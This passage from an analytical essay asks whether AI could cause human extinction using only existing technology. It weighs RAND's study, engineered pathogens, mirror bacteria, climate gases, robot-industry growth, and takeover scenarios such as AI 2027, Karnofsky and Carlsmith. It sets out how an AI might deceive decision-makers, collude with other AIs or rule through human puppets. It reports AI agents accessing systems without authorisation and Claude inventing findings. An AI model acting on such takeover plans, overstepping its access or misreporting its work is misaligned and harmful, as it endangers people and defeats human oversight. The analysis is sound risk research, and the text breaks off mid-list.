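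Armed forces already keep nuclear weapons ready for use. An argument that AI could cause a nuclear catastrophe has to assume that an AI could set them off. RAND's team considered three ways an AI might do so: a government gives it a role in launch decisions, it deceives the people who make those decisions, or it gains unauthorised access to the systems. None of these requires new physical technology. However, nuclear war would be a poor choice for an AI with the goal of surviving, because it would wreck the power grids and factories that the AI's hardware depends on.

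### A disease that leaves nobody

Natural epidemics have never come close to ending humanity. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. Diseases that Europeans carried to the Americas killed about 90% of the Indigenous population, by one estimate that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction.

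An engineered disease could be deadlier, but Vermeer points out that even one that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A town of 10,000 would have one survivor on average, and many survivors might die later for lack of food or medicine. But for the species to survive, only a few groups would need to find one another.

The figure of 99.99% also depends on everyone catching the disease. If one person in a thousand never caught it, more than eight million people would survive, however lethal it was. During the 1918 pandemic, American Samoa quarantined ships and recorded no influenza deaths, while neighbouring Western Samoa lost about a fifth of its people. Communities facing a disease that killed nearly everyone would have even stronger reasons to isolate themselves.

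Vermeer's team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone infected, and that an AI could help spread them quickly worldwide. No such pathogens exist, so this route to extinction has only been argued to be physically possible, even though it uses ordinary laboratories. The team saw isolated communities as the main obstacle, because the AI would have to find and kill the people in them separately. They could not determine whether the scenario was likely.

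Other researchers are equally unsure. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one assessment that the likelihood of extinction from an engineered pathogen is extremely low, and another, by the philosopher Toby Ord, that it is as high as 1 in 30 over the coming century. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks disease is more plausible as a contributor to extinction than as the sole cause.

A catastrophe requires far fewer deaths than extinction. A pandemic as deadly as the one in 1918, which arose naturally, would kill between 80 million and 400 million people today, well above Sotala's threshold of ten million. A somewhat worse disease could bring down food, water and power supplies by making too many workers ill or afraid to leave home. The argument that AI could help someone cause mass death through disease therefore has much stronger biological support than the argument that it could cause extinction the same way.

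### How much AI helps in the laboratory

*How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) lists recent headlines about AI-made viruses and chatbots that gave scientists advice on biological weapons. Such headlines show little about how much difference AI makes to someone doing this work. Some controlled tests measure this, and their results are mixed.

AI does very well on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published in April 2025, covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Expert virologists correctly answered about 22% of the questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%.

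Results in the laboratory were much less impressive. In mid-2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to eight weeks to attempt harmless tasks that use the same skills as work on viruses. About 5% of those with AI assistance completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet. The difference is too small to show that AI made people worse, and the AI group did slightly better on most individual tasks. But the AI's guidance did not give most beginners the skill to complete the work.

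AI has also begun to design simple viruses. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University announced that an AI model had generated complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They built and tested about 300 designs, and 16 worked. The viruses could not infect people, and the team had excluded human and animal viruses from the model's training data.

The models in these tests are more than a year old, and current ones are much stronger, so the results are best treated as a minimum. Automated laboratories could also make beginners' poor lab skills irrelevant, as in the project where GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots. Still, all of this work stayed close to known biology. It shows AI making existing skills more widely available, which raises the risk of mass death. But it provides little evidence on whether an AI could design something that killed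 nearly everyone, because nobody knows how to do that with or without AI, and no responsible laboratory would test it.

RAND's team thought an AI would need either human helpers or widely available general-purpose robots to carry out a biological attack. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND suggests that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Human helpers are the more immediate concern, because an AI could pay people who did not know what they were working on.

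Better detection would make extinction harder even if it failed to prevent an outbreak. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on RAND exercises about a scenario in which AI makes someone better at working with viruses. Proposals from the exercises include stronger biological surveillance and early warning systems. Every week of warning gives more communities time to isolate themselves, and a disease can't cause extinction if enough of them succeed.

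### Mirror bacteria

A proposed organism called a mirror bacterium might overcome the protection that isolation gives. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known organisms use one form to build their proteins and one form to build their DNA, and a mirror bacterium would use the opposite form for each.

Immune systems, and the viruses and microbes that prey on bacteria, rely heavily on recognising molecules by shape, so they might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium. In December 2024, a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making one. They argued that it could infect people, animals and plants and spread through the environment, and that the risk was "of unprecedented scope and scale". Their paper's first author, Kate Adamala, had once worked towards mirror cells herself, and her laboratory later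 helped to build SpudCell.

Mirror cells do not exist yet, but the warning led scientists to meet in Paris and Manchester during 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating them. Few people at the meetings defended making mirror cells. Participants mostly argued about how far short of that goal research should stop, because individual mirror-image molecules are harmless and may be useful as medicines that the body breaks down slowly.

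Mirror bacteria matter to RAND's analysis because they would not need infected people to carry them. If they grew in soil and water, they could reach a remote village that shut out every visitor, and they might also kill crops. They would keep spreading even if the AI that released them stopped working. Nobody knows whether they could find enough usable food in the wild or whether some immune defences would still work against them, and making one to find out would be unsafe.

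Nobody has made a mirror bacterium by any other method either. Chemists have built mirror-image proteins and pieces of genetic material, but a living mirror cell is still only a physical possibility, and the scientists who warned about mirror life thought it was probably at least ten years away. Part of the difficulty is that SpudCell's ribosomes come from a natural bacterium, and no mirror bacterium exists to supply mirror-image ones. An AI might shorten the work, but mirror life doesn't belong in an argument that claims to use only existing technology.

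### Warming the planet on purpose

RAND's team did not think ordinary climate change could cause extinction, even if an AI made it worse, because people could move towards the poles. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill also consider the direct risk of extinction very low. However, Kemp and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have neglected the worst cases.

Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave no habitable place on Earth. That is less than the mass of plastic made each year. Vermeer's team called this scenario a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of their hypothesis, which makes it more important to their study than the other two routes.

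Vermeer's article gives no calculation for the claim, and a rough one suggests less warming. Suppose that someone released 300 million tonnes of a gas as potent as the strongest ones in industrial use. It would trap about 6 extra watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, roughly as much as tripling the carbon dioxide in the air. ÓhÉigeartaigh gives 2.5–4°C as the likely warming for each doubling, and a tripling is about 1.6 doublings:

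1.6 × 2.5°C = 4°C and 1.6 × 4°C ≈ 6°C

One model predicts that at about three times the present level of carbon dioxide, the low clouds that shade the oceans would break up, adding another 8°C of warming. The researchers stress that this is very uncertain.

Warming of 14°C would make much of the tropics deadly and ruin most of the world's farming, and billions of people might die. But Earth was about that warm 50 million years ago, when relatives of alligators lived in the Arctic, so the polar regions would probably stay habitable. On these figures, 300 million tonnes would cause an immense catastrophe but not clearly extinction. RAND's conclusion could still be right if the climate responds much more strongly than this estimate assumes, but the comparison with plastic isn't enough to support it.

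That comparison also makes production look too easy. Chemical companies can handle hundreds of millions of tonnes of material, but plastics plants do not make these gases. Producing 300 million tonnes in ten years would take 30 million tonnes a year, far more than present output, and would require new factories, raw materials and a great deal of electricity.

Secrecy would be harder still. In 2018 scientists reported that about 13,000 extra tonnes a year of a banned ozone-destroying gas were entering the atmosphere, and they soon traced much of it to eastern China. RAND's scenario involves more than 20,000 times that amount. Storing the gas for a single release would not hide it well, because a leak of only 0.01% a year would release 30,000 tonnes, more than twice the annual amount the scientists had noticed.

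The underlying chemistry is in use, but the scale and secrecy are assumptions. An AI that could arrange this without anyone stopping it would already have extraordinary influence over industry and governments. RAND's researchers found it unclear what AI would contribute, and a human organisation with the same influence could presumably do the same damage.

### More than one disaster

An attacker could combine methods. RAND's team thought a disease would not need to kill more than 99% of people if nuclear strikes hit the places where survivors gathered. They also thought a small surviving population might die out in the next natural disaster, even if it could otherwise recover. ÓhÉigeartaigh also finds a mixture of causes more plausible than any single one.

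Combining disasters lowers the number of people each has to kill, but isolated groups could still survive. If two independent disasters each killed 99% of people, about 820,000 would survive both, the same number as after a disease that killed 99.99%. In reality, those who survived the first would often be the best placed to survive the second, such as islanders with their own food. The disasters could also interfere with each other, since a war that destroyed airports and power stations would destroy much of what an AI needed to carry out the others.

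An AI with access to existing weapons or biology could plausibly cause a catastrophe, but none of the routes RAND examined leads to extinction without either an unproven technology or a long campaign against the survivors.

### An AI that is already in control

*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, by the Dutch campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, disputes RAND's conclusion on the grounds that a superintelligence would not limit itself to three methods that people had thought of. The Observatory does not propose a new weapon, and one reader replied that the obvious next step was to describe a method that would work.

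The article's main argument doesn't depend on unproven engineering. Conquerors rarely kill everyone in the territory they want. The Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, or about 0.01% of the population by the Observatory's count. An AI might gain control of humanity by killing a similarly small share of people, with the help of propaganda and hired workers. It could then cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan". According to a later comment defending the article, the AI would have billions of years to do so.

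This exposes a gap in RAND's study. The obstacles it describes depend on people being free to scatter, hide, investigate and fight back. They would be much weaker against an AI that controlled the police, the food supply and the communications network. If it could decide who received food, it would not need a disease that killed 99.99% of people. Limits on what a single strike can do are therefore weak evidence about extinction after a takeover. Greenblatt's guesses are consistent with this, since they put most of the extinction risk after the takeover.

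Another reader complained that the Observatory had changed the question. The complaint is partly fair, because the Observatory's reply doesn't show that RAND's figures for warheads or pathogens are wrong. RAND asked whether an AI could exterminate humans who were still able to resist, while the Observatory asks what could happen to them after they had lost. But Vermeer's article is called *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, and an answer to that question has to cover both cases.

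The Dutch example supports less than the Observatory claims. The bombing came after five days of fighting, and the threat of more was credible because a large German army was already in the country. The Dutch also surrendered in the hope of surviving, and an AI planning to kill everyone would have to keep that hope alive for as long as the killing lasted. Finally, outside armies ended the occupation after five years. There would be no outside armies if an AI controlled the whole world, but its regime could still break down through revolt, conflict between AIs or failing machinery.

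After taking over, the AI would therefore have only as long as it could hold on to power and keep its hardware working with fewer and fewer people to maintain it. That might be long enough, since a few decades of control would allow it to do far more than any sudden attack could. It could kill by old methods such as famine, but the argument would then depend entirely on whether an AI could gain and keep control.

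## Could an AI keep industry running without people?

An AI that killed everyone would have to repair its own power lines, service its own cooling systems and replace its own failed chips. RAND's team listed the ability to keep running without people among its four requirements. To do so indefinitely, an AI would need self-sufficient industry, meaning mines, power plants, chip factories and robots that can maintain and copy themselves without human labour.

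AIs would clearly need self-sufficient industry only to run a lasting world without people. An AI could cause mass death without it, for example by starting a nuclear war and then shutting down when the power failed. An AI could also take over without it, because if it controlled governments and companies, it could keep people at work. Extinction is less clear. An AI could in principle destroy humanity and itself together, but its machines would have to keep working until they had hunted down the survivors.

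### Robots in place of nanotechnology

A forum essay, *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, makes much the same distinction. The writer thinks nanotechnology became so prominent because of the speed, secrecy and independence it would offer. The essay then supposes that nanotechnology is impossible and that no AI is vastly more intelligent than people. In that world, an AI could still kill everyone in three steps:

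1. It gains control of one country, perhaps as the secret adviser to a politician or through a military coup, and rules through human puppets.
2. It builds a robot economy there, in which robots make more robots and hidden data centres could survive an attack.
3. It attacks everyone else with many diseases at once, nuclear weapons, and swarms of drones to kill the survivors.

This plan could use something else in place of nanotechnology, but it needs the robot economy. The writer calls chip factories the main difficulty and guesses that the second step might take around a year.

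That guess is hard to reconcile with the rest of the plan. The writer also expects that the robot economy would need to grow to about the size of the whole world economy. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so even a fully automated US economy would have to double twice. North Korea, which the writer suggests as a suitable place for a secret adviser, produces less than a thousandth, so its economy would have to double about ten times or more. The writer admits that hiding all this could be difficult. Satellite cameras couldn't see underground factories, but the factories would still need fuel and ore, and they would give off heat.

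### Does dependence protect people?

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people provide its energy, raw materials, chips and networks. A superintelligence would presumably recognise this and try to preserve humanity, just as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen. It could treat people as superfluous only after someone had automated mining, shipping, power plants, chip factories, data centre construction, cable-laying and the logistics that connect them. The researchers expect that to take a long time, with each major step giving people a chance to intervene. They therefore consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely.

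They are right that no present AI could maintain itself. But its dependence on people would protect us only until robots could do the work, and a hostile AI would have a reason to develop those robots sooner. Dependence would also protect fewer people than they suggest, because an AI that needs chip engineers, miners, electricians and the farmers who feed them doesn't need all eight billion of us. Nor would it prevent a takeover, since rulers have always depended on the people they ruled.

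The chances to intervene matter only if people take them. Companies are trying to automate most of the industries on that list to make money, so each step may look like progress rather than a warning. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into building power plants for it. They propose teaching people to recognise manipulation, as companies already do with fraudulent emails. That would be a weak defence against a superintelligence, and it would not stop investors who wanted the power plants anyway.

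### Following a chip back to the mine

Most advanced AI chips come from TSMC in Taiwan, where a silicon wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months. Vehicles on overhead rails carry the wafers from machine to machine, and people seldom touch them. An AI could nearly do this work alone, but it is only one part of the very long chain needed to make chips.

Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that make the finest patterns on the wafer. Inside each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second, and mirrors direct the resulting light onto the wafer. If one of those mirrors were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre. Each machine has around 100,000 parts, and ASML buys from thousands of suppliers. Its engineers assemble and test each machine, take it apart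 for shipping, rebuild it at the customer's factory and help keep it working.

The wafer starts as quartz, which refiners turn into silicon that is at least 99.9999999% pure. To grow a single crystal, they melt the silicon in a crucible that must also be extremely pure. Most of the quartz for these crucibles comes from mines around the small town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. Hurricane Helene stopped the mines in 2024, and crews needed about two weeks to restart them. Other companies, mostly Japanese, supply the light-sensitive coatings.

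All of this takes a great deal of electricity; TSMC uses close to a tenth of Taiwan's supply. The chain therefore also includes power stations, fuel, and large transformers that can take years to arrive. Nearly every machine in the chain contains chips, including the machines that make chips. An AI could automate the chain gradually while people ran the rest, but it would still need them until it had automated every essential link.

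Machines already do much of industry's repetitive work. In Western Australia, driverless trucks haul iron ore while operators watch from Perth, well over a thousand kilometres away. At the Japanese manufacturer Fanuc, robots build other robots and can run unattended for weeks. People still install and repair the equipment, bring supplies and deal with unexpected problems. Those jobs are hard to automate because they vary from day to day.

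An AI might not have to copy the whole supply chain. It wouldn't need most of what human industry makes, such as food and clothing, and it could use older kinds of chips that don't require ASML's most advanced machines. But older chips do less computing for the same electricity, and making them still requires pure silicon and precise equipment.

### Living on leftovers

An AI might not need new chips soon. Suppose it inherited the world's computers, lost 9% of their remaining computing power each year, as Forethought expects of data centres in orbit, and needed only 1% of the original total. It could continue for about 49 years, since 0.91⁴⁹ ≈ 0.01. Hardware may fail faster as it ages, but unused spares would fail more slowly.

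Electricity would run short much sooner. Coal and gas plants need regular fuel, and a national grid could fail within days if nobody operated it. But a small AI could run off the grid. A server with eight powerful AI chips uses about 10 kilowatts. In a sunny place, solar panels average around 40 watts per square metre over day and night, so enough panels to cover a tennis court could power one server, with batteries for the night and some extra panels for cooling.

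This supports Steven Byrnes's suggestion that a few robots could slowly rebuild without people. An AI that started small would need only robots good enough to maintain the equipment and each other, and would then have decades to build the rest. It would eventually need self-sufficient industry, but not at the start. The robots would be the weak point, because they currently wear out far sooner than chips.

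### Robots in 2026

Production of humanoid robots is growing very quickly from a low level. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Unitree alone accounted for more than 5,500 of them, according to its prospectus, as summarised in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Counts for the first half of 2026 disagree. According to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), one research firm counted 19,100 worldwide, another, Counterpoint, counted just over 22,000, and a Chinese industry group counted more than 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Counterpoint counted another 16,000 or more in the third quarter, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

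Few of these robots do industrial work. *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) gives Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of the year. More than 60% of the robots went to entertainment, education, research and data collection, 13% went to manufacturing, and 5% went to warehouses and logistics. Factories and warehouses worldwide therefore received about 4,000 robots, and many of them are being trialled.

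Tesla has replaced two car production lines in California with one for its Optimus robot. By August it was making several hundred robots a week, according to *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026). Most are for testing and collecting data. Those in Tesla's factories perform specific tasks in supervised areas, and their hands are fragile. In October, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, postponed deliveries to other companies until about the end of 2027. Musk said that the AI, the design and the reliability all need work, and that the robot must not wear out after a month of use, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026).

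The Chinese company UBTech, which sells mainly to factories, sold 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to KrASIA's *UBTech's full-size humanoid robot revenue jumps 1,445% in H1 2026* (2026). UBTECH's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) gives revenue of 590.3 million yuan for these robots and related services, or about $95,000 per robot. In January, the company said its latest model was at most half as efficient as a human worker, according to MERICS's *UBTech*. VnExpress' *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* adds that people must change the robot's hands between tasks and that UBTech hopes to reach 80% of human efficiency by 2027.

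Soft materials are particularly hard for robots to handle. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes garment-factory robots that have to separate two pieces of fabric. The robot distorts the cloth if it grips too hard and can't pick it up if it grips too gently.

Robots are also getting better at working in unfamiliar places. The American company Figure tested its robots on tasks such as folding towels and making beds in 30 homes they had not encountered before. The robots completed 56% of the trials, compared with 9% for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). This is rapid progress, but a robot that succeeds 56% of the time would complete five such tasks in a row only about once in 18 attempts. It could often try again after a failure,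 but not if it had broken the machine it was meant to repair.

Almost all of this evidence comes from companies that sell robots, so the problems they admit with hands and wear are more convincing than the successes they report. Their customers are cautious too. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

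| Job | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Carry wafers through a chip factory | In use |
| Drive mine trucks while people watch remotely | In use |
| Weld and assemble on a fixed production line | In use |
| Sort and carry goods with a humanoid robot | Shown in part |
| Handle cloth, cables and other soft things | Shown in part |
| Repair many kinds of machine without human help | Shown in part |
| Build a chip factory and get it working without people | Physics only |
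| Run and copy the whole chain, from mine to chip | Physics only |

### People build the first factories

An AI that lacked good robots could start by relying on human workers. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues published in 2025, describes how this might happen. An American company's AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027. In 2028 it persuades the US military that China is building terrifying weapons, and China's AI makes the same case to the Chinese government about the US. Both governments create special economic zones in which an AI plans production and normal regulations don't apply.

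People who have lost their jobs to AI move to the zones for very high pay. The AI directs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses, down to the details of factory construction. Most of the new factories make equipment for more factories. By the end of 2028, the zones produce a million robots a month. The zones would double in about a year if they were cut off from the human economy, and trade with it makes them grow even faster.

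In 2029, the two AIs agree to a peace treaty that secretly serves their own aims. The AI attacks only in 2030, once robot industry has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. It spreads dormant diseases, triggers them, and then sends drones after people in bunkers and submarines. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that a misaligned AI could move against humans by then because it has automated enough of the economy to survive without them.

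The story could use something other than a disease, but it wouldn't work without the robot economy. It avoids the forum essay's problem with secrecy because people pay for the factories, build them and are proud of them. Instead, it makes a political assumption, that two rival governments would go on trusting their AIs for years. People in the story would have all the chances to intervene that Richards and colleagues rely on, but wouldn't use them.

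Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a similar path in three stages. AI first makes human workers more productive by directing them. Robots then replace the workers, and robot factories build more robot factories, at first doubling about once a year. Much later, nanotechnology might cut the doubling time to weeks or days. Forethought expects growth to speed up because manufacturers get better at making things as they make more of them. It estimates that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

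*AI 2027* supports its doubling time partly by noting that a car factory makes its own weight in cars in less than a year. The comparison is loose, because a car factory buys its steel, glass and electronics from other companies, and cars can't build car factories. Binder (2026) provides better evidence in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, using US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others and what buildings and machines each one holds. Binder calculated how fast the whole system could grow if robots and AI replaced all human labour and the system reinvested its output in expansion.

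Binder estimated that an automated economy would double about once a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays. This would require no new science apart from the AI. A modern economy grows much more slowly, mainly because people consume about four-fifths of what they produce and extra factories are useless without extra workers. If the automated economy reinvested only half its output, it would still double every 20 months.

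### Thirteen doublings

Suppose the world has 100,000 robots that can do any physical job, and that they and the industry around them multiply until there are a billion robots. That 10,000-fold increase takes just over 13 doublings, since 2¹³ is 8,192. The total time depends on how long each doubling takes.

| How fast the robots double | Time to reach a billion |
|---|---|
| Every two years | 27 years |
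| Every year | 13 years |
| Every quarter | 3.3 years |
| Every year at first, with the growth rate doubling after every five doublings | 8 years |
| Every year at first, with the growth rate doubling after every doubling | 2 years |

The last two rows use the two ends of Forethought's range. In the last row, the thirteenth doubling would take about two hours, and no ordinary factory could build hundreds of millions of robots in that time. So unlike doubling every year, the fastest version of the industrial explosion needs something like nanotechnology before it ends.

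An AI may need far fewer than a billion robots. Working day and night at human speed, a billion robots would do as much as about four billion people working 40-hour weeks, more than the world's present workforce. If ten million robots were enough to keep an AI going, the number of doublings would halve, to between six and seven. Nobody has worked out how small an industry could be and still make its own chips and robots, and the answer would affect the timetable as much as the doubling time does.

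These calculations also start from robots that don't exist yet. Total production of humanoids will probably pass 100,000 in 2027, but those robots can't do every physical job, so the first doubling has not begun.

How quickly robots wear out also matters a lot, because factories have to replace broken robots as well as add new ones. If robots last five years on average, factories have to build about 0.9 a year for each existing one to double the fleet in a year. If they last a month, factories have to build nearly 13. Musk's remark about robots that wear out in a month therefore describes a serious obstacle, but engineers have overcome it with many other machines.

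### Testing the bottlenecks

Cost is unlikely to be the limit. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. If it works around the clock, it pays for itself in six weeks. By the same arithmetic, a $95,000 robot that is half as efficient as a human would pay for itself in about nine months, which many companies would accept. But it would have to work day and night for those nine months with little human attention, which today's humanoids can't do.

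The supply of parts limits how many humanoid robots can be built for a few years. Denain and Rivière found that factories make plenty of cameras, batteries and bearings, but only enough precision gearboxes for about 500,000 humanoids a year. More dexterous hands could triple the number of gearboxes in each robot. New factories take at least six to nine months to build in China and usually two years or more in the West. Musk said on a Tesla investor call that "there is no supply chain" for Optimus, the company's humanoid robot, so Tesla has had to create one or make the parts itself.

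If robots suddenly became much more useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. *AI 2027* puts production at 12 million robots a year two years earlier, although it does not limit them to humanoids. Unlike *AI 2027*, Denain and Rivière assume ordinary managers are in charge and mostly leave out robots that build robots. The earlier date depends on how much a superintelligence could speed up construction, and there is no direct evidence on this.

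War production gives some idea of how fast a robot industry could grow. American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, doubling about every eight months. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with enormous government funding. But wartime factories grew by taking steel, machines and workers from the rest of the economy. A young robot industry could do the same, so robot production might double every few months at first. Once the industry was larger than the rest of the economy, it would have little left to take and could grow only as fast as the whole system could copy itself.

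Energy could limit growth to a slower pace. A reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that a factory running on solar panels can't double until the panels have generated as much energy as it took to make them. Modern panels do this in roughly a year. If half of their output goes into making more panels and the rest runs the robots and factories, solar power doubles in about 17 months. Doubling every quarter would require panels that recover that energy in a little over two months. The objection is therefore much stronger against very fast growth than against Binder's figure, which it barely weakens. Binder gets a similar result using a different method, with a doubling time closer to two years for an economy that gives up fossil fuels.

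Binder also considers jobs that robots can't learn. If people still had to do one task in 20, displaced workers could move to the remaining tasks, and production could grow 20-fold before running out of workers. This is a good answer to doubts about economic growth, but it doesn't help an AI that wants to get rid of people, because an economy that is 95% automated may stop when the people doing the other 5% disappear.

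Binder's tables have a similar limitation. They measure what industries buy in dollars, but a very cheap input can still be essential. Mining is only about 1% of output, so higher mining costs would hardly slow growth, but without pure quartz, production of new crucibles and then new wafers would soon stop. An AI could find substitutes or stockpile what it needed, perhaps over years while people still worked for it. But it would have to identify every such dependency before it attacked, including work that people do without writing anything down.

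We could learn a lot from a small trial about how close AI is to keeping industry running without people. Someone could leave a group of robots with a mine, a solar farm and a machine shop for a year, with no visitors or deliveries, and count how many robots still worked at the end.

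## Which arguments need no new machines?

An AI that still needed people to run its power stations could try to control those people through money, software, companies, armies and governments. Several prominent arguments rely on these means and don't require nanotechnology, although some depend on robots more than they first appear to.

The most carefully laid out argument that needs no new machines is in the philosopher Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It concerns AI systems that can make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as strategy, engineering and persuasion. The table gives its six premises and the probability Carlsmith assigned to each in 2021, assuming the premises above it are true.

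| Premise (by 2070) | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
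| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives about 5%. In 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%.

Physical technology matters mainly to the fifth premise. Carlsmith lists many ways an AI might gain power, including hacking, hired labour, political influence and new weapons, and says it could rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling useful services. If ruling out every unbuilt machine halved the fifth premise's probability from 40% to 20%, the total would fall from about 5% to 2.6%. All these numbers are guesses, and Carlsmith calls the total "highly-unstable", but other means could clearly replace exotic machines in this argument.

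### Hundreds of millions of copies

Many people assume that an AI would have to be far cleverer than humans to defeat them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, disagrees. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AIs of roughly human ability could win by numbers:

1. Someone builds an AI that can do nearly anything a person can do from a computer.
2. The computers that trained it can run hundreds of millions of copies.
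3. The copies want to overthrow humanity and work together.
4. They acquire money, human allies and a base that nobody can shut down.
5. They build up enough force to overpower everyone else.

The second premise follows because training an AI takes far more computation than running it. If training took 10³⁰ operations and each copy needed 10¹⁴ a second, the same computing power could run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky puts the figure at several hundred million, or 5–10% of the world's working-age population. But if each copy needed a hundred times as much computation, the same computing power could run only about 3 million.

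Training on that scale would need a great many computers, but not a new kind. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 32 million of them would have to run at full speed for a year.

Karnofsky assumes the third premise for the sake of argument. Copies of one model might cooperate easily, but AIs from rival companies could have different aims, and people could use some AIs to watch others. He replies that such a balance of power wouldn't protect us if the AIs preferred to side with one another. That is true, but the main uncertainty is whether they would.

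The fourth premise has more support, because criminals and spies already do similar things. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Russian agents have used the messaging service Telegram to recruit strangers in Europe for sabotage, including an arson attack on a London warehouse in 2024. These cases show that people can steal a fortune and hire others to commit crimes from far away. However, British police caught the arsonists, and an AI would have to find its own protector, whereas the North Korean hackers had a government to protect them.

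The fifth premise depends most on physical equipment. Karnofsky suggests that the AIs could build military robots, make biological weapons, or infiltrate enough computers to disable other people's equipment. They might also be operating many drones already, or make a deal with a government that has an army. Without new robots or weapons, they would have to rely on infiltration and allies. The argument would still hold, but its conclusion would be less likely, because the AIs would need soldiers who kept obeying them after the AIs' aims became clear.

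### What hacking could achieve

An AI could gain money, computers and secrets by hacking, but killing large numbers of people this way would be much harder. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff restored it within hours by operating switches by hand at the substations. To cause mass death, an attack would have to keep power or water off across many countries for weeks or months while people tried to repair the damage. Nobody has come close to that, though it would become easier if companies stopped employing people who could run the equipment manually.

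AI's ability to hack is improving quickly. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI, reported in 2025 that leading models completed about half of its apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In April 2026, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result shows that an AI can carry out a long attack unaided, but not that it could beat an alert security team.

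People have already used AI to carry out cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. The group set the aims, and Claude did 80–90% of the work, according to Anthropic. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have found things that it had not.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It reached both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026) in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. OpenAI says in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation during internal training and evaluation. Xinhua reports in *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) that the model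 was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards on public products. Science Media Centre's *EXPERT REACTION* describes another case, in which an OpenAI agent reached the open web during a test and hacked a prominent startup by itself.

These incidents show that agents can cross legal and technical boundaries outside the company that runs them, without anyone asking them to. They don't show that the agents wanted power, because an agent that pursues an assigned task too persistently could do the same thing. A statistics portal gives no control over hospitals or power stations, so the incidents are better evidence about unauthorised behaviour than about physical danger.

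### Handing over control

An AI might not need to break into institutions that people had already put it in charge of. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes how this could go wrong. Paul Christiano is an AI safety researcher who once led OpenAI's work on alignment. The argument runs as follows:

1. People train AI to pursue things they can measure, such as profit or reported crime, because what they really care about is harder to measure.
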